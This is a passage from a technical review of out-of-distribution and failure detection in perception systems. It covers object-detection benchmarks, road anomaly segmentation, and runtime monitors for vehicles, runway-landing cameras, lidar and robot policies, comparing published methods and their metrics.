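Training tends to push the scores of unknown objects below the threshold. Annotators draw boxes only around the trained classes, so a camel or a wheelie bin in a training photograph counts as background, and training penalises the detector for boxing it. Such objects are common. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) ran a detector with a much larger vocabulary on 10,000 test images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and found at least one object from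 outside the labelled classes in 16.5% of them. The training images probably contain such objects at a similar rate.

The share of unknown objects that a system flags is therefore a product:

share flagged = share that get a box × share of those boxes that the score flags

If a detector draws boxes around 30 of 100 unknown objects and the score flags 90% of those boxes, the system flags 27 objects and misses 73. The score looks excellent on its own because the 90% excludes the 70 objects the detector didn't box.

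The standard benchmark for this task, from 2022, measures only the last factor. It uses one detector trained on BDD100K and another trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled categories. The unknown objects come from COCO and OpenImages, two larger collections of everyday photographs, with images that show a trained class removed. Every box on these images counts as unknown, and every box on the detector's own test images counts as known. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates the two groups.

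An image with no boxes affects neither number. Montoya and colleagues counted how often Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, produces no boxes for an image.

| Detector trained on | COCO images with no box | OpenImages images with no box |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 36% | 27% |
| BDD100K | 45% | 59% |

A score with a perfect AUROC of 1 would thus raise no alarm in 59% of the OpenImages photographs. The benchmark can also count a score as successful when the detector has missed the unknown object. For example, if the detector overlooks a camel but mistakes another part of the picture for a car, rejecting that "car" counts as a success.

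### Counting the objects themselves

Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark to measure whether a system finds the unknown objects. They checked the images by hand and removed those containing classes the system was trained on, including many with people or parts of people. Some images showed a dining table, a PASCAL-VOC class, but were labelled only for the cutlery and food on it. The researchers then added new images, for a total of 7,767.

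The images for the PASCAL-VOC detectors are divided into near and far sets. The near set contains objects that resemble a trained class, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes (similar to dogs) and laptops (similar to televisions). The images for the BDD100K detectors are called "farther" because everyday photographs differ even more from driving scenes.

They also borrowed measures from open-set detection, a related field which trains detectors to box unknown objects as a separate class. These measures compare a system's boxes with the labelled positions of the unknown objects. Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. The system boxes 30 of them, flagging 12 as unknown and giving the other 18 the label of a class it was trained on. It also flags 8 boxes that contain no labelled object.

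- **Unknown recall** is the share of unknown objects that the system finds and flags, here 12%.
- **Unknown precision** is the share of flagged boxes that really contain an unknown object, here 12 out of 20, or 60%.
- **Normalised open-set error** is the share of unknown objects that receive a trained label, here 18%.

The remaining 70 objects are ignored, which AUROC and FPR95 would not reveal.

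Montoya and colleagues tested YOLOv8, RT-DETR and two versions of Faster R-CNN with scores that included softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, ViM, ReAct and ASH. Averaged over the detectors, the methods correctly identified about 14% of the near unknowns. In the farther sets, this fell to about 3% for scores that use the detector's outputs, with or without its features, and about 9% for scores that use only features or other internal activations. Precision also fell sharply there, and more of the flagged boxes contained no labelled object.

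Near unknowns were thus easier to find than distant ones, the opposite of the usual result for image classification. This can happen because the system finds an unknown object only if the detector boxes it and the score then flags it. A zebra looks enough like a horse to get a box but is hard to flag for the same reason, while a less familiar object would be easy to flag but seldom gets a box. With invented figures, if a detector boxes 60% of near unknowns and the score flags 25% of those boxed, the system finds 15%. If it boxes 10% of distant unknowns and the score flags 60% of those boxed, it finds only 6%. The results fit this account, since the near sets also had the highest share of unknown objects with a trained label. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend from near to farther unknowns.

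These percentages are not estimates of how many strange objects a car would miss. The farther images are ordinary photographs, and COCO labels things as small as spoons, which a driving detector is right to ignore in a kitchen. The detectors tested on the farther sets were also trained differently from those in the near and far tests, so distance from the training classes isn't the only thing that changes. Comparing near with far is a better test of the effect of distance because the detectors are the same, and it shows the same trend.

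The test also understates precision because some unknown objects in the images are unlabelled, so correctly flagging one counts as a mistake. Recall depends on the detector's confidence threshold, which Montoya and colleagues set to the value that gave the best results on known objects. A lower threshold would let the methods score more unknown objects, but also more boxes that contain only background.

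### Separating the boxes that remain

Scores for boxes have improved considerably. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares several scores on the standard benchmark, using Faster R-CNN, and introduces a new method, PLUM. The table averages their results over COCO and OpenImages. FPR95 is the share of boxes on unknown objects that a score misclassifies as familiar.

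| Score | PASCAL-VOC AUROC | PASCAL-VOC FPR95 | BDD100K AUROC | BDD100K FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.82 | 73% | 0.76 | 80% |
| Energy | 0.83 | 59% | 0.78 | 58% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.57 | 97% | 0.88 | 58% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 61% | 0.90 | 41% |
| PLUM | 0.93 | 37% | 0.96 | 19% |

Softmax confidence misses about three quarters or more of the unknown objects. PLUM is a version of the Mahalanobis distance that uses length-corrected features, and most of its advantage comes from two changes.

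One change is to adjust for the size of the box. Small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the image produce unusual features even when they belong to a trained class. Suppose familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown objects average 2 more at each size. A large unknown object then has a distance of about 2, far below that of a small familiar object. If half the familiar objects and half the unknown ones are in small boxes, ranking all boxes together gives an AUROC of 0.71, while comparing each box with others of its own size gives 0.92.

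PLUM therefore ranks each box only against familiar boxes of similar size, and it ranks boxes that touch the image border separately from those that don't. For the PASCAL-VOC detector, this kind of comparison raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92, and a further correction for size raised it to 0.93. PLUM also spread false alarms more evenly across groups of boxes. In the BDD100K test, a single threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar boxes rejected none in some groups and 37% in others, while PLUM rejected between 2.6% and 5.8% in each group.

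The other change is that PLUM takes its features from the last layer before the parts of the detector built specifically for the trained classes. When the same method used features from just before the final outputs, its AUROC on PASCAL-VOC dropped from 0.93 to 0.65. Because the information was still present a few layers earlier, the drop supports Li and colleagues' argument that a network needn't keep information that doesn't help it tell its own classes apart.

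PLUM's success may come partly from detecting differences between the datasets' photographs instead of unknown objects. Lee, Park and Kang tested this by placing boxes of the same sizes on empty background, where a score that depends only on objects should do no better than guessing. The AUROC was within 0.06 of 0.5 for three of the four dataset pairs. It was 0.735 for PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, so the images in those two datasets differ in ways unrelated to the unknown objects.

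PLUM scores only the boxes it is given. With BDD100K and OpenImages, it flagged 86% of the boxes on unknown objects. But Faster R-CNN drew no box in 59% of the images, so even if PLUM flagged 86% of the images that had a box, it would raise an alarm in only about 35% of all the images.

### Contaminated tests and a remedy that hides objects

Wu and colleagues also used a detector that recognises over 500 categories to check the standard benchmark's 1,852 OpenImages photographs, which were supposed to contain no trained classes. It found trained classes in 104 of them. These images, under 6% of the total, held 220 known objects, equal to about 13% of everything the tested detectors found in the set. Leaving them out lowered FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

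Unknown objects left unlabelled in the familiar test images also affect the threshold. If a method correctly rejects an unlabelled camel in one of these images, the benchmark counts a false alarm. The threshold must then be more lenient to accept 95% of the "familiar" boxes, so the method misses more unknown objects elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues also point to familiar objects that look odd, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Removing these outliers lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour detection from 54% to 45% on one test. This correction is harder to justify than removing mislabelled images, because the odd-looking birds are still birds and a deployed system will have to handle them.

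Their main proposal is to change the detector itself. They collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the trained classes but don't belong to them, and fine-tuned the detector to treat these objects as background. The next table counts the boxes that a YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K drew on two new sets of 1,000 images each, one of near unknowns and one of far unknowns. Where a score was also used, the count includes only the boxes that scored as familiar.

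| System | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 701 | 666 |
| Original detector and nearest-neighbour score | 363 | 371 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 133 | 85 |
| Fine-tuned detector and nearest-neighbour score | 80 | 47 |

Fine-tuning and the score together removed 91% of the false detections, and average precision on known objects fell by only about one percentage point. The approach also worked on Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. The PASCAL-VOC version still labelled a monkey on grass "bird" and an offshore drilling platform "boat", apparently because of their surroundings.

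But the table counts an unknown object as a success whether the system flags it or doesn't report it at all. The nearest-neighbour score flagged 701 − 363 = 338 boxes in the near set as unknown with the original detector, but only 133 − 80 = 53 with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the warnings along with most of the false labels.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on 100 photographs of horses, and the number of "pedestrian" labels on other horse photographs fell from over 1,000 to about 300. Removing these labels is fine in software that counts cars in photographs, which has no need to label horses. It could be dangerous in a vehicle, because a car that mistakes a horse for a pedestrian will at least try to avoid it, while one that treats the horse as background needs another component to detect that the road is blocked.

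### Checking a detector's labels with a foundation model

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses a foundation model, SAM3, to check an object detector's output. SAM3 finds every object in an image that matches a short text prompt. If the detector labels one object "car" and another "cow", the method prompts SAM3 with both words and compares its boxes with the detector's. It accepts the "cow" label if SAM3 also finds a cow in roughly the same place with enough confidence. If the animal is really an elephant, SAM3 should find no cow there, and the method flags the detector's box as unknown.

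How much two boxes overlap is measured by their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The method requires at least 0.2. With a detector called Deformable DETR, it gave these results on the first few hundred images of each dataset:

| Known classes | Unknown images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | COCO | 0.975 | 6.6% |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 0.946 | 16.5% |
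| BDD100K | COCO | 0.985 | 4.6% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 0.984 | 5.0% |

The best earlier method that needed no training on the task had FPR95 values between 19% and 26%. Some of the remaining errors on OpenImages come from mislabeled images. In one image labeled as unknown, for example, SAM3 correctly confirmed a bottle. Other errors are genuine mistakes, such as a pineapple that both models misclassified as a potted plant.

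The method also catches the detector's ordinary mistakes. At the threshold that rejects 5% of boxes on familiar images, nearly all the rejected boxes were errors, such as a wrong class or a box around nothing. SAM3 failed to confirm a correctly detected object in only 0.27% of cases. A driver or planner would probably want a warning about the detector's errors too, although the benchmark counts such warnings as false alarms.

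The method scored even better when Görnhardt and colleagues required no overlap, which casts doubt on the benchmark. FPR95 fell to 0.7% for BDD100K and OpenImages. Without the overlap requirement, a "car" in one corner passes if SAM3 finds a car anywhere in the image. This works only because the benchmark never puts known and unknown objects in the same image, though they routinely appear together on real roads. On a more realistic test with mixed COCO images, the overlap requirement helped, giving an AUROC of 0.94 and an FPR95 of 16%, against 0.82 and 51% for the earlier method.

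SAM3-O2D2 can't recover objects that the detector never proposed, because it prompts SAM3 only with the labels the detector has assigned. When the detector produces no boxes, there are no labels to prompt SAM3 with. This happened in 37% to 76% of the unknown images, depending on the datasets. Görnhardt and colleagues mention it as an advantage because it saves computing time. Prompting SAM3 with every known class wouldn't help, since an unknown object by definition fits none of them. A broader prompt such as "object on the road" might help, but that would be a different method with its own false alarms.

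### Scoring every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label, so every part of an unknown object gets a score. Early methods applied softmax at each pixel, but most recent ones use networks that predict whole regions, called masks.

A mask-based network such as Mask2Former produces perhaps 100 candidate masks. Each has a set of class probabilities, and a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel for how strongly the mask claims it. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, give the resulting score. If c_i(k) is the probability that mask i shows class k, and m_i(x) is the mask's value at pixel x, then

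P_k(x) = Σ_i c_i(k) · m_i(x)

score(x) = 1 − max_k P_k(x)

On a clear stretch of road, one mask might be 95% "road" and have a value of 0.98. The product is 0.93, so the score is 0.07. If a mattress is lying on the road, the road mask may drop to 0.10 there, while a weak mask that is 60% "car" has a value of 0.20. The products are about 0.10 and 0.12, and the larger one gives a score of 0.88. The mask values don't have to add up to one at each pixel, so the products can be low for every class. The output can therefore indicate "none of these", which an ordinary softmax can't do.

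The score still fails when a mask confidently assigns the wrong class, as when a network labels a tiger "person" or treats a grey box as part of the road. It can also be high on harmless background. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows false alarms on trees and sky, which are trained classes but vary widely in appearance. To reduce these, its method combines the mask score with similarity to text descriptions of the known classes, computed with CLIP.

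In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) draw a filled outline around the mask that covers the road and treat any gap in the mask as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each gap with the 19 known classes. If one class fits with a confidence above 0.8, the gap gets a low anomaly score. Otherwise it gets a score of 0.99. A gap shows that something is covering the road even if no detector would have boxed it. However, this step misses any obstacle that the network includes in the road mask, because it leaves no gap.

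### Results on roads

Most of these methods start from a network trained on Cityscapes and are tested on the same few benchmarks. Fishyscapes has a set of real obstacles from LostAndFound and a "Static" set with objects pasted into Cityscapes images. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track with large, varied objects and an obstacle track with small hazards on the road, some of them photographed at night or in bad weather. RoadAnomaly contains internet photographs of things such as animals and rocks on roads.

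The table below combines results collected by Mu and colleagues and by He and colleagues. Each cell gives average precision, then FPR95, which here is the share of familiar pixels that a method wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. Mask2Anomaly and UNO are earlier mask-based methods, and PixOOD scores pixels individually.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
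|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.28, 72% | 0.16, 17% | 0.16, 71% | not given |
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.89, 15% | 0.93, 0.2% | 0.80, 13% | 0.46, 4.4% |
| UNO | 0.96, 2.0% | 0.93, 0.2% | 0.89, 7.4% | 0.75, 2.7% |
| PixOOD | 0.69, 54% | 0.89, 0.3% | 0.96, 4.3% | 0.94, 0.5% |
| LARAD | 0.97, 2.5% | 0.91, 0.07% | 0.94, 4.0% | 0.78, 12% |

In Mu and colleagues' comparison, a method called MultiShiftSeg had the highest average precision on the obstacle track, at 0.95. On the anomaly track, He and colleagues reached an average precision of 0.95, with a false-positive rate of 3.5% at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95).

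The methods perform much better than plain softmax confidence, but only part of the improvement comes from a better formula. LARAD, for example, uses a large DINOv2 network and trains on artificial anomalies. It also uses softmax confidence to select areas for closer analysis. When Mu and colleagues replaced that guide with a uniform map, average precision on RoadAnomaly fell only from 0.941 to 0.933. Training on one source of artificial anomalies instead of three lowered it further, to 0.894.

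One of those sources addresses a weakness of novelty scores, which can miss a familiar object in a dangerous place. A traffic cone, for example, looks the same in the lane as it does at the roadside, where it is harmless. Mu and colleagues made over 6,000 training images by moving objects that already appear in Cityscapes onto the road, so the network learns to detect objects that are out of place rather than objects it has never seen. It still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, which they attribute to textures and layouts missing from the training scenes.

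No method in the table is best on every test. PixOOD leads on LostAndFound by a wide margin, but on the anomaly track it wrongly flags more than half of the familiar pixels when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. LARAD's false positive rate at that setting (FPR95) is 0.04% on the Static set but 12% on LostAndFound. Mu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the tiny, isolated obstacles in LostAndFound. LARAD may also have learned to detect signs of editing, since both its training data and the Static set use pasted objects.

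### How much the road tests can show

The test sets are small. Yan and Elger list 100 test images in SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, 327 in its obstacle track and 60 in RoadAnomaly. For Fishyscapes, they use 100 validation images from LostAndFound and 30 from the Static set. With so few scenes, a difference of one or two hundredths in average precision between the leading methods is weak evidence that one is better.

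Researchers also chose or built the images to show something strange. In the anomaly track, unknown objects fill about 14% of the pixels. Tests on those images show how well a method outlines a strange object, but they give little idea of how often it would raise a false alarm on an uneventful drive.

Even a low FPR95 can mean many falsely flagged pixels. An image from the anomaly track has 1,280 × 720 pixels, of which nearly 800,000 are familiar on average. At an FPR95 of 2.5%, a method wrongly flags about 20,000 of them, enough to fill a square 140 pixels wide. Whether that would stop a car depends on where they fall, because specks along the edges of buildings are much easier to filter out than a solid patch in the lane.

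A method can catch 95% of unknown pixels and still miss many of the unknown objects. A cow near the camera may cover 100,000 pixels and a brick farther away only 500. A method that outlines the cow perfectly but misses the brick catches 99.5% of the unknown pixels and only half of the unknown objects.

Computer-generated scenes can make tests larger and more varied. The BRAVO challenge, a competition for segmentation networks, tests the detection of unknown objects together with accuracy and calibration on altered images. Montoya and colleagues suggest following its example by adding synthetic objects to their own benchmark. But as with the Static set, a network might detect the editing instead of the object.

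Testing on video matters because an alarm has to arrive in time. Yan and Elger point to a photorealistic video dataset whose measures include whether a method's output stays consistent from frame to frame and how accurate it is once its delay is counted. Among the methods that Mu and colleagues compare, one takes 0.37 seconds per frame, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 10 metres. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds, during which the car travels about 2 metres, but it was run on different hardware.

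A system that measures distance with two cameras or lidar can detect an obstacle without recognising it, because anything that stands half a metre above the road is an obstacle whatever its class. Mu and colleagues applied this idea in separate work, using stereo cameras to locate unknown objects in three dimensions. Measuring depth works better for a mattress or a fallen tree than for a thin plank, which barely rises above the road.

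## Does detecting novelty predict failure in vehicles and robots?

Many of the mistakes a vehicle or robot makes involve kinds of objects it was trained on, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. A novelty score can predict these mistakes only if errors are more common on unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary images, that correlation is weak, and monitors trained on examples of failure predict errors far better. Novelty predicts errors better when a scene looks very different from the training set, and also in robots, where a mistake often creates an unfamiliar scene.

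### Familiar errors and novel successes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show the difference between detecting novelty and detecting errors with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The network mislabelled 6.3% of the ordinary test photographs, none of which a perfect novelty detector would flag. When they brightened the photographs in three steps, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Rejecting every photograph at the first step would discard about four correct labels for each wrong one. It is also unclear at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, while most of the labels are clearly right or wrong.

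They therefore propose judging monitors by the errors they catch. If f(x) is the network's label for an image and Ω(x) is the correct label, the network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor accepts every input that the network gets right and rejects the rest. Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection, which is another name for failure prediction. Two networks trained on the same photographs make different mistakes, so they have different scopes and need different monitors, but a perfect novelty detector would flag the same inputs for both.

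Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, using the known source of each image, to find out how much one would help. They tested it with two network designs and 27 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images showed new classes, had a changed appearance, or contained small alterations designed to fool the network. For new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the networks' errors, and the errors it missed were on familiar images. In tests with the other two kinds of image, it caught a smaller share of errors and rejected many correct answers.

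Even 93% is too favorable, because the figure depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a network mislabels 5% of 10,000 familiar images and, inevitably, all of 10,000 novel ones. A perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 novel images, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. Novel inputs are rare on most drives, so even a perfect novelty detector could miss most of a vehicle's perception errors.

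The choice of test also changed which monitors looked best, as it did in Jaeger and colleagues' classification study. One of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box, records the range of feature values in the training images and rejects anything outside it. It stood out for the share of errors it caught, but not for the share of unfamiliar images. When the researchers left out training images that the network mislabels, a simple version of the monitor caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with a very small loss of precision. There is no reason to leave those images out when the goal is to detect novelty, since they are as familiar as any other training image.

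Later work, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, has adopted the same standard. It seems the right standard for a monitor meant to stop wrong answers. But developers can count errors only on inputs that have been collected and labelled, so a monitor could do well on this test and still miss errors caused by weather that the test data didn't include. For this reason, Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in the test.

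### When does an error matter?

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should instead ask whether the whole robot can still do its job. Their position paper reports no experiments and is based on two hypothetical machines, a delivery drone and a household robot arm.

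A drone that fails to detect a nearby tree may crash, whereas failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species will probably have no consequences, even though the bird is the more novel input. A useful monitor therefore needs to account for the drone's position and speed, and for how the planner will respond to the missing information.

How long an error lasts also matters. A drone flying at 15 metres a second and processing ten frames a second loses 1.5 metres of warning if it misses a tree in one frame, and 30 metres if it misses the tree in 20 frames in a row. Long runs of errors are likely because a robot's successive inputs are correlated. A vehicle usually spends a whole trip in one kind of weather, whereas developers shuffle together training images from many trips and kinds of weather.

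Sinha and colleagues also point out that a robot must always do something, even after an alarm. A drone that can no longer rely on its camera might sensibly land, but not above a busy road. A household arm has an easier option because it can leave an unfamiliar object alone. Robots can also influence how unfamiliar their surroundings become. If a drone learns how other aircraft behave while it flies slowly and cautiously, its predictions may fail once it flies aggressively, because the others react differently. Slowing down would bring it back to conditions like those in its training data.

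### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for one serious error, an object detector missing a person. They ran a YOLOv8 detector on labelled photographs from COCO and marked an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. These marks served as training examples for the monitor, KGFP, which works as follows:

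1. It takes the detector's internal features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and combines them.
2. It runs the same image through DINO, a general-purpose foundation model and the predecessor of DINOv2. The detector's features are refined using DINO's.
3. Two small networks convert the detector's refined features and DINO's features into vectors of 64 numbers, e_d and e_f.
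4. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, e_d · e_f / (|e_d| |e_f|).

Training pulls the vectors together for safe images and pushes them apart for unsafe ones. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles, so Zimmermann and colleagues expect an input that neither network can encode meaningfully to set off the alarm by default.

They compared KGFP with ViM, nearest neighbours and GRAM, three novelty scores fitted to the detector's features on safe images. GRAM checks whether correlations between features stay within the range found in training. The shifted images came from COCO-O and included cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. AUROC here measures how well each score separates unsafe images from safe ones. The last two columns give the share of people in each monitor's accepted images that the detector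 found, with thresholds set to reject 5% of safe COCO images.

| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary images | AUROC, shifted images | People found, ordinary images | People found, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | 0.53 | 0.52 | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| ViM | 0.53 | 0.66 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 0.69 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| KGFP | 0.93 | 0.80 | 84.5% | 34.2% |

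On ordinary images, the novelty scores were barely better than guessing. This is expected because the safe and unsafe images came from the same source and the unsafe ones were no more unfamiliar. On shifted images, KGFP's lead narrowed because it became less accurate and two of the novelty scores improved. For sketches, the detector found 34.1% of people in the images accepted by ViM, a novelty score, but only 29.5% in those accepted by KGFP. An unusual style can itself make the detector fail, so novelty predicts errors better on shifted images.

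KGFP's advantage in recall also nearly disappeared on novel images. In Zimmermann and colleagues' results, recall on these images was 34.2%, although they conclude that KGFP achieves 85% on both familiar and novel ones. Even in the novel images that KGFP accepted, the detector missed about two thirds of the people.

As Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is between a supervised method, KGFP, which learned from labelled failures, and novelty scores that did not use those labels. A fairer comparison is with a classifier trained on the same labels using only DINO's features. With this classifier as the monitor, the detector found 69.1% of people in accepted ordinary images. Another version of KGFP used both DINO's features and the detector's but replaced the angle with an ordinary small network, and it reached 83.7%. The angle therefore adds little. Most of the gain comes from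 combining failure labels with the detector's own features, which may contain traces of people the detector found but dropped for low confidence.

Some of the 0.93 may also reflect crowds. The test images contain four people on average, and missing any one of them makes an image unsafe, so a monitor can do fairly well by recognising crowded scenes. That would still be a useful warning, but the 0.93 would then overstate how well the monitor identifies the detector's weaknesses.

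### Monitors for a runway camera

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) added three monitors to a small YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in images from the camera of a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits of a normal approach, which are part of the system's operational design domain. The second measured novelty by comparing each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checked the detector's logits against ranges recorded from its correct detections, much as Outside-the-Box does with features.

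The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated test images, counting a poorly placed box as an error. Dario and colleagues report each monitor's results as shares of all images. The rates below are recalculated as shares of either the wrong images or the correct ones.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach limits | 23% | 20% |
| Image novelty | 20% | 19% |
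| Detector's logits | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would do about as well as the novelty monitor. Only the logit monitor rejected images the system got wrong much more often than images it got right. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors. Three monitors with the same rates that rejected images independently of each other would catch about 51%, so the combined result isn't strong evidence that the monitors address different threats, although Dario and colleagues regard it as such.

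They then altered the images at three levels of severity. The results for some of the alterations separate novelty from failure very clearly:

| Images | Detector wrong | Rejected for novelty | Rejected for logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Light random noise | 32% | 100% | 15% |

Medium fog made the detector only slightly worse, yet the novelty monitor rejected four fifths of the images. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate but did not change how many images the novelty monitor rejected, presumably because brightness, colour and the other two measures stayed mostly within their usual ranges. The logit monitor barely responded to fog, blur or noise. The most severe noise made the detector wrong on 82% of images. The novelty monitor caught all of these errors, and the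 logit monitor caught 6% of them.

The novelty monitor was deliberately simple, and a better one might have detected the blur. Dario and colleagues argue that rejecting every noisy image may be acceptable if noise is rare, but they conclude that none of these monitors leaves the system available often enough for safety-critical use.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes identifying which internal features the network relies on for its answer and discarding the answer if those features are absent. An image might look normal and produce a confident output without activating them, and a check on the input alone would not catch this. The paper notes that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists three things to monitor: the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. The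 last of these has lacked an established monitor.

### Missed objects in lidar scans

*TRIM* predicts a similar error in a detector that uses lidar. It is meant to flag any frame in which the detector misses a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The monitor summarises each channel of the detector's internal activations with five statistics, such as the average and maximum, and passes the summaries from the last few frames to a small network trained on labelled misses.

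The test used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a collection of urban driving recordings, and the detector missed something in 918 of them. The AUROCs were:

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence | 0.44 |
| Distance to the nearest error-free training frames | 0.62 |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.69 |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.70 |

Confidence predicted misses worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain more objects to miss but also more objects for the detector to be confident about. The nearest-neighbour novelty score reached 0.54 in the test on missed people, somewhat better than on ordinary images. Training on labelled misses improved on that score by more than the extra frames did.

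Even the best version would make a poor alarm. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. At that setting, it would flag about 4,700 of the 6,019 frames, and only 18% of the flagged frames would contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames. *TRIM* therefore describes the monitor as a supporting signal that takes little compute and should be supplemented with other evidence.

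### What a robot monitor can measure

Robots that handle objects increasingly use a learned policy, a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Policies that take an instruction are called vision-language-action models. The policy plans a short series of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the policy plans again. One attempt at a task is called a rollout, and it usually counts as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task. A monitor can check the robot's observations, its plans or the policy's internal features for signs of failure.

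A monitor can learn what observations from successful rollouts look like and flag those that differ. For example, random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. The copy tends to be less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so its error serves as a novelty score.

**Plans.** Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one are for the same moments. If the two plans disagree, the policy may be behaving erratically. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses this idea in a measure called STAC, which in simplified form is

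STAC = D(π(a | s_t), π(a | s_{t+k}))

Here a is the overlapping part of the plans, s_t and s_{t+k} are the situations at the two planning times, and D is a statistical distance between the probabilities that the policy π gives to different movements. The monitor samples many plans each time because two single plans could differ even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a good policy may be equally likely to reach around a cup from the left or the right.

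STAC would miss a robot that steadily repeats the wrong movement, because the robot's actions are consistent. The full monitor, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress on the task. Sentinel needs no examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes tests on three simulated tasks, including closing a box, and one physical task, tucking in a chair.

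**Hidden states.** A small network, called a probe, can use the policy's internal features to estimate the risk that a rollout will fail. SAFE, a monitor from 2025, trains such a probe on successful and failed rollouts. It labels every moment of a failed rollout "failure", including those before anything went wrong. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), Park, Li and colleagues object that this mislabels many normal movements. Their own probe learns to score at least one moment of a failed rollout as riskier than every moment of a successful one, and to give higher scores after the sharpest rise in risk than before it.

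All three kinds of evidence describe the present, but the monitor in *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts future risk. ReAP learns to estimate risk from camera images of successful and failed rollouts. A second network predicts how the image's features will change if the robot carries out its planned movements, and ReAP estimates the risk from those predicted features. It raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk is too high. When the researchers gave the second network movements from a different rollout of the same task, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so the network does use the planned movements.

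### Results in simulation and on physical robots

Liu and colleagues compared these approaches on four policies in simulation and one on a physical robot. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed rollouts that set off an alarm and the share of successful rollouts that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. FIPER combines observation novelty with uncertainty about the robot's actions.

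| Test | RND (novelty) | FIPER | STAC | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.72 | 0.81 | – | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Simulation, π0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Simulation, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Simulation, Fast-WAM | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Physical, folding cloth | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Physical, stacking plates | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
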